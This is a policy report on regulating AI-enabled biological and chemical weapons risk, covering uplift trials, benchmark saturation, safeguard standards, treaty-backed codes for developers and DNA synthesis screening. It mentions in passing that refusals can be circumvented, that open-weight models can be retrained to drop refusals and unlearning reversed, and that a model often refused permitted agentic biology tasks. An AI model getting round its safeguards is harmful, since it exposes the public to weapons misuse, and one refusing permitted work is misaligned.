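First, the regulator would have to choose an outcome. The ratio for completing the core sequence was 0.79, so the models would pass easily. They would also pass on the pooled estimate of 1.42, but its range includes 2, so the regulator could not be confident that the true ratio was below the limit. The result also depends on which participants are counted. The gain in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among everyone who enrolled, but met it among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, with 79.7% succeeding against 62.5%.

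The size of the trial matters just as much. The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core sequence. Far fewer did, and they later calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A model that doubled a novice's odds would therefore have passed about two times in three. If the law required action only after a trial found statistically significant uplift, a developer could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people.

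A ratio also leaves out people's starting chance of success. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance matters less than raising a 20% chance to 30%, though the first ratio is larger. Estimating the danger from either change still depends on judgment. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A legislator could use this as a considered guess by informed people, but not as a measurement that a company could be fined for exceeding.

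Finally, the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants had no specialised biological AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Adopting 1.42 as a legal baseline would go against this warning.

Trials can still be useful to regulators. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading benchmarks, and took a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The co-author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each release. A government could write this into law. Developers would run the quick tests before every launch, a pooled fund would pay for the trials, and the regulator would revise the quick tests when a trial showed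 they were misleading.

### Tests that age

The quick tests become less informative as models improve. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52% on the virology test and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. With scores this high, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it knows less than an expert. A still higher score would add little information, since nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scores 60% is than one that scores 52%.

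Harder tests also become outdated. Leading models already match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to carry out multi-step work such as designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. In a real laboratory, an older OpenAI model wrote and ran a robot protocol that successfully assembled DNA. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the publicly described biological benchmarks in recent model reports have all saturated rapidly, and that developers reveal very little about the quality of most of their other tests. Developers have a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge can itself be a guide to making weapons.

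A statute that names a particular test will therefore soon require a useless one. Legislators should write the question into law, such as whether the model would materially help a novice make a known pathogen, and let a regulator choose and replace the tests. The regulator can keep sensitive tests confidential. It should also require testing of a version of the model without trained refusals. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often refused tasks in which an agent uses biological tools, which left too little data to judge the model's ability.

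### Which result triggers which consequence

Developers have not agreed on when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate known weapons from novel ones, but OpenAI looks at the user's skill, while Anthropic pays more attention to the resources of the group that the model would help. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead sets a limit of one in 20 on how often the deployed system answers forbidden questions. The same model could reach one company's threshold and fall short of another's. It could also stay within xAI's limit because of a good filter, although it would be dangerous without one.

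Developers also treat doubt differently than a court would. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that the models would. If the law requires proof of uplift, the trial by Hong and colleagues does not trigger any safeguards. If the law requires safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out serious uplift, the same trial leaves them in force. The second rule is better for a treaty duty to prevent, because blocking some questions unnecessarily does less harm than missing a threat that could kill a great many people. It does burden legitimate biologists, which is a reason to pair it with access for vetted researchers.

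A common capability threshold may be a long way off, but governments can agree sooner on how to judge the safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, makes seven recommendations for doing this. The first two would have developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including how often they block harmless questions, how easily users can get around them, and what the model does when users succeed. Shared benchmarks would have made OpenAI's and SecureBio's refusal scores for Astra comparable.

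The third recommendation is that developers report on each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model. A company might put strong filters on its chat service and weaker ones on the version that other businesses build into their products, and a single report could describe only the chat service. GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards tighten as a model becomes more helpful *within* a capability level, and how developers reassess those safeguards after new findings. At present, a model that barely reaches a threshold and one that far exceeds it can face the same requirements. The last two recommendations concern vetted researchers, who would get fuller access in exchange for extra oversight.

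GovAI outlines how these results could be combined into "safeguard levels", each showing which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. The levels would suit a statute well, because the law could require a higher level when tests cannot rule out help to novices, and the highest when they cannot rule out help to experts. But GovAI has only sketched the levels, and it notes that current evaluations mostly examine the model itself and do not yet cover everything around it, such as account checks and monitoring after release. A regulator that adopted the standard today would have to leave these gaps or fill them itself.

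### Who runs the tests and who is told

In most of these instruments the developer tests its own model and writes the report. This is a reasonable first step because the developer knows the model best and can test it earliest, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published for three models in spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. The comparison used *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. The standard comes with a three-page template, and a legislature could easily make such a template compulsory. Officials could then see what a developer had not tested, but not whether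 it had tested honestly.

Outside evaluators can help keep developers honest if they get enough time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. The terms of access affect what a test can establish. SecureBio, for example, had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. This was the right setting for measuring the model's ability, but it meant the test could not measure how well the filters worked. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals. A government that read only that "an outside body tested the model" would overestimate what the test had established.

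Evaluators may also depend on the companies they judge, for money as well as for access. The novice trial had two funders, one of which was the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers protected their results well. They registered their plan in advance, an outside statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the work did not know which group had produced it. The funders had no authority over the design. A law should require such protections, and it should have developers pay into a common fund so that no company chooses its own examiner. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that set out a framework for independent auditing. Deciding who is qualified to be an evaluator is a separate task that several countries would do better to share.

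The results go to offices that have little to do with weapons treaties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the developer's four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters, that office receives the assessments in summary form. In Europe, the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's 27 member states belong to the BWC but the EU itself does not, so each state might want to cite reports that it has never seen. A drafter can fix this with one clause requiring that a summary go to the ministry responsible for the treaties.

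### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company that earns $2 billion a year trains a general-purpose model called Alder with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder outscores every expert on the virology test, but a small laboratory trial with novices is inconclusive. In its framework, the company promises stronger safeguards once a model has been "shown to significantly increase" a novice's success in the laboratory. The company decides that Alder has not met this condition and plans to launch it with ordinary filters.

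California's law applies in full because of the size of the model and the company. The company must publish its framework and a report summarising its risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can then read that Alder outscored the experts, and a journalist or a rival may well object. But the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million is for developers that break their own frameworks, and the company has fully followed its own, so the launch goes ahead.

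The European rules require more. Alder is well above the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. If it has signed the code of practice, it must look specifically at chemical and biological misuse. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can show that Alder is similar to a model already known to be safe, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers already make the kind of comparison needed for the first exception. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes checking whether a new model scores consistently below an older one on biology benchmarks. Alder scores above its predecessors, so this exception should not apply.

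The company sends its report to the AI Office by the time of launch and does not have to wait for permission. The Office may disagree with the company's reading of the inconclusive trial. It can demand information, test Alder itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. The Commission can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Any of these steps would likely come after Europeans have started using Alder.

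Under the Chinese rules, a company in Shanghai that had trained a model identical to Alder would have to assess the service and file it before offering it to the public at home. The national standard for this assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Alder could meet the standard even if nobody had measured whether it helps a novice grow a virus. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, does warn that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and make existing controls ineffective. But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it can still file.

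The Chinese regulator could therefore stop Alder before launch but might have no reason to. European officials would have a reason but might act too late, and California would have informed the public but could do little else. A government that wanted Alder's tests to count under Article IV should require evaluations like those in the EU's code, make the report due perhaps 30 days before launch, and give itself the power to delay the release if the report does not rule out serious uplift. This would stop short of requiring full approval, because a model could launch if the government did nothing within the 30 days. New York's legislature went further in the first bill it passed, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped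 the ban.

### Published weights

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to change the model after a bad result. The twice-yearly trials that METR describes explicitly rely on this. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than the quick tests suggested, its developer can tighten the filters the same week, so a few months of slightly higher risk may be tolerable. If the developer has published the weights, it can't impose tighter filters on people running their own copies. The Commission could order Alder withdrawn from the market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

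The tests before release must therefore be stricter. A user who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and may also be able to restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove. The Frontier Model Forum reports that methods for making a model forget can be reversed with relatively modest effort. Evaluators should try both before release, and also connect the model to common biological tools, so that they test the model a determined attacker would have a month later. The Chinese standard and xAI's limit both rely on the original version's refusal rate, which is of almost no use to a government here.

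A government could also require the developer to offer a model only through its own servers for, say, six months, and to publish the weights afterwards if nothing serious emerged. That would allow time for one laboratory trial and for outsiders to find unexpected uses. Developers of open models would object that rivals gain from the delay. Researchers in countries that cannot afford hosted models, or whose users the hosts exclude, would have a better objection, since the BWC also promises members the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This is a good reason to keep the waiting period short and to apply it only to models whose tests have not ruled out serious uplift.

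Even this would come too late for many biological AI models. A survey of 375 such tools found safeguards on only 3%. In a separate assessment of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open. A new law could cover their successors, but only if the developers are within its jurisdiction.

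## Getting a treaty body to back a code of conduct for AI developers

A national testing law applies only within that country, and many makers of biological AI models work in countries that have no such law. Developers anywhere can sign a code of conduct, though its duties apply only to those who do. Backing from the members of a weapons treaty would give the code some authority, but less than the word "endorse" suggests. Under the BWC, even that backing can take years to negotiate. The closest precedent, a set of guidelines for biologists, was finished in 2021, and BWC members were still arguing in August 2026 over which verb to use to express their support.

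### What backing does

A treaty body's backing does not make a code binding on companies or change governments' duties. A state can back a code without ever passing a law based on it, and a government cannot claim to have fulfilled Article IV merely because its developers have signed the code.

A treaty body's backing gives governments a common text to work from. A small country with no AI regulator can copy the code into its own rules. A ministry that wants to supervise developers can tell them that about 190 governments approved the standard, and a developer that refuses to sign will have to explain why. If BWC members later disagreed about which measures are "necessary" under Article IV, the code would be some evidence of what a careful state expects of developers, though much weaker than an agreed understanding of the article.

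The verb a treaty body uses to back a code affects how much of this the code can achieve. The BWC appears to have no official ranking of these verbs, but the bargaining over the biologists' guidelines shows how delegations rank them.

| Verb | What members express | Its place in the dispute over the biologists' guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Take note | They know that the text exists | Iran's preference in August 2026 |
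| Acknowledge | The text has some standing, but they do not clearly approve of it | The weakest verb China would accept |
| Welcome | They are glad that the text exists, without adopting every line | The chair's draft of October 2025 |
| Endorse | They approve of the content | The original request by China and Pakistan |

The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" signals neither approval nor disapproval. The other three express growing degrees of political support, and a government that has endorsed a code will find it awkward to dismiss it later. None of the four commits a state to do anything, so any commitment has to come from the rest of the sentence, such as a promise to report on how developers are using the code.

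### The Tianjin Guidelines

The biologists' guidelines are the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. According to a working paper in the United Nations records, work on such a code began in 2015, and China and Pakistan submitted a version to BWC members in 2016. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the Chinese government and the BWC's support office held a seminar in Tianjin on a draft in June 2018.

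Scientists then took over much of the drafting. Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, hosted about a year of discussions, which produced ten short principles. Under these principles, scientists should follow the law and ethical standards, manage risks at each stage of their research, train their colleagues, and weigh possible harm before publishing. Institutions should watch for misuse of their equipment and expertise. The principles include no deadline, no named recipient for reports, and no consequence for ignoring them.

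This may be enough for the guidelines' main purpose of reaching scientists who have never thought about biological weapons. In *Statement on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, Gronvall (2022) told BWC members preparing for that year's review conference that gaps in scientists' awareness persisted despite many efforts under the treaty.

Large AI developers already know why weapons knowledge matters, so they would learn almost nothing from a list of principles. The university groups that build biological AI models are closer to the audience for the Tianjin Guidelines. Few of these models have safeguards, and some of their makers may never have considered adding them.

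China took the finished guidelines to BWC members in September 2021. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* reports that China and Pakistan encouraged more than 180 countries to adopt them. In a working paper published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries asked the 2022 review conference to endorse the guidelines and to encourage everyone concerned to adopt them voluntarily. The United States supported endorsement at the time. But the conference abandoned its article-by-article review, where an endorsement would normally have gone.

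### Bargaining over one sentence

The request went to the BWC Working Group, which is preparing recommendations for the 2027 review conference. In the chair's draft of October 2025, the group would "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use by stakeholders". This is weak support, since it treats the guidelines as one model among several and doesn't require anyone to follow them.

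CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that the US delegation still could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines without mentioning any others. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports, gives this as an example of how domestic political change alters a country's position in Geneva.

Naming other codes alongside Tianjin, such as the World Health Organization's (WHO) 2022 guidance on responsible life science, would seem to answer that objection, but BWC members have trouble agreeing on lists. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a disagreement in February over whether to name bodies such as the WHO in the text on science advice. In another dispute, someone suggested moving a list of assistance offers to a footnote, and someone else warned that this would open a "Pandora's box" of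 further footnotes.

According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed deleting the sentence on the first day of the August session. Russia opposed the deletion, though only "tangentially". Iran proposed that the group "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledging" them. China replied that earlier text had said "endorse" and that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. CBW Events records no settlement of the dispute during the rest of the week.

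Members have made faster progress on the draft report as a whole than on this one sentence. They had agreed on about half of the text when they finished in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). After the February session they had agreed on about 75%, formally or informally, and after the August session on 93.5%. The remaining text includes the hardest issues, such as sanctions and the role of consensus. Every agreed paragraph is provisional, because a state that rejects the final report is not bound by the parts it accepted earlier.

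The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the members' annual meeting from 14 to 16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In that case the sentence on Tianjin would be lost along with everything else, including the new science body that could review a code for AI developers.

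The chair's draft of October 2025 provides little basis for an AI code. None of its seven recommendations on science and technology mentions AI, but one encourages members to develop or update voluntary codes for professionals, and another concerns national measures to "prohibit and prevent" misuse arising from "emerging and converging technologies". An AI code could support either recommendation, but the second is more useful because it uses the same verbs as Article IV.

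### How one state can block

The working group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a sentence out of the report. Before the August session, CBW Events reported that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, and identified Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and named the BWC as one of the forums where they would cooperate more fully.

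An automatic transcript of the closing meeting, published by the United Nations, shows how states can block wording. Pakistan's delegate had led a small group on the proposed science body and brought back new wording for a paragraph. Russia asked to put the whole paragraph in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed, because the paragraph was linked to the principle of consensus. Germany also wanted brackets around the words "by consensus". Russia then asked to return to the chair's older text, and Pakistan gave way. The small group's wording dropped out of the draft within minutes, without a vote.

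At the same meeting, the United States proposed that a planned body on international cooperation "may" report on its work, which would make reporting optional. Iran refused and asked for "will". France pointed out that delegates had already failed to settle this in private, and members left the question open.

A state can also withhold agreement on one subject to gain something on another. Russia wants members to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad. Iran has submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Neither proposal concerns AI, but either country could refuse to accept a sentence on AI until it got what it wanted. Russia also objects to observers' rights to address BWC meetings. AI companies could attend only as observers or in a national delegation, so they might not be allowed to explain their own code.

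The sponsors of an AI code should plan for objections from the United States as well as from Russia and Iran. The United States is the country that wants to delete the Tianjin sentence, and in August it alone refused to join a compromise on geographical and gender representation among the treaty's science advisers. Importing countries may object too. They have complained for decades that exporters deny them biological technology, and they could see identity checks on users as another denial. The code should therefore require developers to give refused researchers of any nationality the reasons and a way to appeal, as far as the law allows.

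Sponsors of an AI code who cannot get consensus can still seek co-sponsors, as China and Pakistan did when they invited all BWC members to co-sponsor their working paper. A paper co-sponsored by 60 governments would not be a BWC decision, but those governments could start using the code immediately.

### The chemical route

The OPCW is an easier place to begin than the BWC, because its members can vote when they fail to reach consensus and its director-general can start expert work himself. He announced a working group on AI in July 2024, and it published its final report in March 2026. BWC members have spent four years negotiating whether and how to create a standing science body.

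The OPCW also has its own precedent in the Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015, which promote the responsible practice of chemistry. Chemists from more than 20 countries helped write them as material for professional societies to use in their own codes. The guidelines cover subjects such as education, safety, accountability and oversight. Nobody signs them, and the OPCW does not check whether chemists follow them.

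The working group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses what makes such texts effective. A 2005 workshop held by the OPCW and the international chemists' union concluded that long-term success depends on educators, professional associations and journal editors bringing the treaty's rules into courses and professional guidance. Later work cited in the report found that codes of conduct are most effective when scientists, policymakers and security experts keep talking and working together. These findings are plausible, but they do not prove that the Hague Guidelines have prevented any misuse.

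The AI working group's members came from 14 countries and worked in universities, in the technology and chemical industries, or on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. They met in person three times in 2025 and heard 26 presentations, half from invited experts. China hosted the June meeting in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the group's work.

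None of its 16 recommendations calls for a code for AI developers. The OPCW working group instead recommends that the organisation's staff do the following:

- keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification;
- tell these companies about the risks of misuse and encourage them to adopt safeguards;
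- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals;
- draw up a list of signs of misuse, possibly through workshops with experts from member states, so that national authorities can recognise it.

The group also says vendors could check a user's identity and purpose before giving access to advanced functions, block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test a model for dangerous abilities before release. It adapted these safeguards mainly from proposals for biological AI models and presents them only as possibilities.

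A code written only for chatbot makers would miss many of these vendors. Some offer "black-box" services in which a customer submits a chemical structure and receives a plan for making it. If the customer then sends the plan to a remote automated laboratory, he may never buy the ingredients or touch the equipment himself. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of his activity, but the vendor and the laboratory could see his requests. The group's suggested warning signs therefore include unusual patterns of queries, sensitive requests sent through anonymised connections, and rapid work on new ingredients with no clear commercial or research purpose. The group intends the list for governments, but vendors will usually see these signs first, so the list belongs in their code too.

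### Writing a code that a developer could break

A code adds something to a statement of values only if an outsider can tell when a developer has broken it. No company could be shown to have broken a clause such as "Developers should remain mindful of the potential misuse of their models". An auditor could, however, check compliance with a clause such as "A signatory that closes an account over suspected weapons work keeps the records for two years and informs the national contact point within three days." Under the October 2025 draft, BWC members would encourage one another to set up national contact points, so there might be an office to receive the report.

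A code for developers of frontier models would need at least these duties:

1. **Testing.** The developer tests each model before release, including a version without trained refusals and with common biological tools connected, and publishes the results in a shared template.
2. **Safeguards.** If the tests cannot rule out serious help with a weapon, the developer adds safeguards that outsiders have tried to defeat.
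3. **Warnings.** The developer reports suspected weapons work to its government and warns other signatories about new methods of getting around safeguards, within the limits of privacy law.
4. **Published weights.** The developer does not release a model for download until it has completed the tests and an outside evaluator has reviewed the results.
5. **Annual reports.** The developer states which duties it met and which it did not, and loses its place on the list of signatories if it fails to report two years running.

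A three-person university group could not do all of this for a small protein model, but it could answer a short questionnaire about the model's training data and capabilities, and ask for an outside review if the answers raise concerns. Without a lighter version like this, the code would attract companies that already have safeguards but would not cover most tools that lack them.

The Tianjin Guidelines are a good model for choosing who drafts an AI code. A Chinese university, an American one and an international network of academies worked on the text together, so no single government or industry could claim it. An AI code needs the same balance among Chinese and American developers, academic model builders, chemical software vendors and independent testers. The Frontier Model Forum could contribute technical text but should not lead the drafting, because it represents the large developers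 the code is meant to restrain.

The code should be in use before anyone takes it to a treaty body. Developers would first sign it and publish at least one round of reports. Two or three governments from different regions would then submit the code to the 2027 review conference as an annex to a working paper. Developers would need to sign by early 2027 to have any reports ready for the conference.

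Sponsors could ask for a sentence such as "The Conference takes note of the Code and requests yearly advice on how developers are carrying it out." "Takes note" is the weakest verb in the table and the one Iran preferred for the Tianjin guidelines. The request for yearly advice would do more good than a stronger verb because it would give members a reason to return to the subject, so sponsors should be willing to give up "endorse" to get it.

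### Review by the planned science body

The yearly advice could come from the science and technology advisory mechanism that BWC members hope to create in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, it would have three parts. Each member state could send one expert to a Review Group, which would make a first assessment of each topic. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then prepare findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow questions. The draft lists voluntary codes of conduct and the governance of science among the subjects for advice, so members would not need to widen the mechanism's remit to include an AI code.

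A temporary group would be the best place to begin. The draft describes the Reporting Committee's members as coming from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations, and does not mention AI companies. A temporary group could include outside experts and invite others from industry. It could compare the signatories' reports with the code, identify missing tests and suggest new warning signs. Its findings would go to the Reporting Committee and the Review Group.

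However, the mechanism could not audit a company, because the draft gives it only advisory functions. The draft funds one four-day meeting of the Review Group and two three-day meetings of the Reporting Committee each year, and AI would be only one of their topics. Ten days would not be enough to check how developers had run their tests.

Consensus rules would also limit the mechanism. The review conference would choose its broad themes by consensus, if that disputed phrase stays in the text, so one state could keep AI off the list. The experts would also adopt their reports by consensus, but the reports would include any minority views. A lone expert could weaken a report's conclusions but would find it harder to suppress the other experts' opinions.

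In August, members agreed that the mechanism's Review Group would report to them every year and that the review conference would receive a compilation every five years. But unless members also let the annual meeting act on the advice, the first decision based on it would have to wait until about 2032, by which time developers will have replaced their current models many times.

Drafters can reduce this problem by dividing the code into a short core and an annex. The core would contain the duties to test, protect, report and warn. The annex would contain the particular tests, templates and warning signs. Signatories could update it every few months, and the mechanism could comment on it every year. States should back only the core, because they are unlikely to approve an annex that companies can rewrite.

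Under the draft, experts must disclose conflicts of interest to the mechanism's chair, who tells the other members, and the meetings are closed. An employee of an AI company could therefore help judge a code his employer has signed, and the public wouldn't know about the conflict. The declarations should be published whenever the experts are considering a code for industry.

### Whether a backed code does harm

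One criticism of voluntary codes is that they are empty. The Tianjin guidelines give this some support, since they contain no enforceable duties and five years of diplomacy have produced one contested sentence within the BWC. But this is a drafting problem, and clauses specific enough for a developer to violate would largely solve it.

The other complaint is that a code can protect companies from regulation. A developer's lobbyist could tell a legislature considering compulsory tests that the company already follows a code backed by the members of the BWC, and that the treaty text calls the code "voluntary". Delegations in Geneva argued over that word in December 2025. Western European delegations said that it was unnecessary in a sentence that only "encourages" an action and might weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted a clear line between what is obligatory and what is voluntary. Both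 positions are reasonable for a treaty, but a company could quote the Russian version to oppose a national law.

Supporters reply that codes make it easier to legislate later, because developers find out which duties are practical and officials get a text that they can turn into a statute. For example, signing Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. California could fine a large developer that copied the code's duties into its published framework and then ignored them.

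In both places, though, a law gave the voluntary text its force. The reply is therefore most convincing for countries that have no rules yet and might copy the code into law, and for academic developers that no regulator oversees. It is weakest in the United States, China and the European Union, which have most of the leading developers and can already legislate. A code backed by a treaty body could do damage there if it delayed a law.

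To reduce this danger, states should back the text without certifying the companies that sign it. The OPCW working group likewise said that its proposed list of vendors would not amount to an endorsement of any of them. The review conference should also end the sentence it adopts with the words "without limiting any measure that a member takes under Article IV". If one state rejects those words, the sponsors should withdraw their request for backing. The signatories could still hold one another to the code, and no company could use the treaty's name to argue against a national law.

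## Agreeing one screening standard for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening works even when someone has planned a weapon with a downloaded model that no code of conduct covers, because the supplier checks only the order and the customer. Several screening standards already exist, and they differ more in whether anyone verifies suppliers' checks than in what suppliers should check. BWC members would do best to agree on how well screening must perform and who tests it, and leave the software and the list of dangerous sequences to bodies that can update them quickly.

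### Why suppliers are a good place to check

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and physical material.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law to make DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping compulsory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an announcement by FAI, one of the organisers. The burden of such a law would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so the support of the American DNA manufacturers that also signed is more significant than that of the AI companies' heads.

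Screening is also easier to verify than a developer's safeguards, because an inspector can place a test order and see whether the supplier stops it. The inspector doesn't need access to the supplier's software or its customers' secrets.

Screening does almost nothing about chemical weapons, apart from toxins that someone could make from a gene, and it can't reveal a state weapons programme that makes its own DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch (quoted from a report in the journal *Science* by Wang, 2026, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

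### From order to delivery

When a university laboratory developing a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus, the supplier first needs to know who the customer is. The US government's 2023 guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, recommends verifying the legitimacy of everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This includes both the buyer and the person who will use the material. For an established university, the supplier may have done most of this work when the laboratory opened its account.

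Software then compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) describes this step under the 2024 US framework. Suppliers checked every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and could use commercial, free or in-house software. They could exempt a sequence that matched a listed organism but posed no known risk, since dangerous viruses share many harmless genes with ordinary ones.

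The vaccine laboratory's order matches, so the software flags it and a trained employee reviews it. A flag means only that the order needs a closer look. The employee confirms that the laboratory exists, that it works on this virus and that the gene suits the project. In this case the supplier fills the order and keeps a record.

If the answers don't make sense, the supplier refuses the order and reports it. Reporting the order matters as much as refusing it, because a customer who is turned away can try another supplier.

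### The standards on offer

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that the technology could be used for good or harm. Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s, before the US government issued guidance.

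| Standard | Status | Who has to follow it | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | In use | Companies that join | Mostly the companies themselves |
| ISO 20688-2 | Published in 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or a buyer requires it | Outside auditors, if the supplier hires them |
| British guidance | Published in 2024 | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers on the EU market, if it passes | National authorities, if it passes |
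| US national policy | Issued in November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | A federal standards agency |
| China's Biosecurity Law | In force since 2021 | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents | Government departments |

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, wrote the protocol that many large companies follow. Its members screen both orders and customers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a supplier that already screens, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

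ISO 20688-2 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies that includes those of China and the United States. It covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, including biosecurity. A supplier can hire an auditor to certify that it meets the standard, and buyers in any country can ask for the certificate. This makes the standard more useful across borders than a protocol that belongs to a group of companies.

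The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, tries to lower the cost of screening by giving away software called the Common Mechanism. SecureDNA, another nonprofit project, screens orders free of charge for suppliers anywhere. But Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that suppliers must still pay staff to connect free software to the ordering system, assess what it flags, protect clients' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. A small supplier in a poor country could therefore have the software but be unable to afford the staff to use it well.

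Britain's guidance that suppliers should screen has no legal force. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal duty throughout the EU. In its analysis for the proposal, the Commission recognises the same commercial penalty that Gammack describes. The European Parliament and member governments can still change the text, so a drafter shouldn't rely on its details yet.

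China matters greatly to a common screening standard because ChinaTalk estimates that it has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Its Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and special biological agents to register their purchases, and forbids private individuals from buying them. But China does not appear to have published a national rule on how suppliers should compare sequences or which customers they should refuse. Some Chinese suppliers may screen voluntarily or under unpublished government instructions, but a foreign government would have little evidence for judging whether Chinese practice met a common standard.

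### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set in an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a considerably stricter system than the 2024 framework it replaces. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rules will take full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in.

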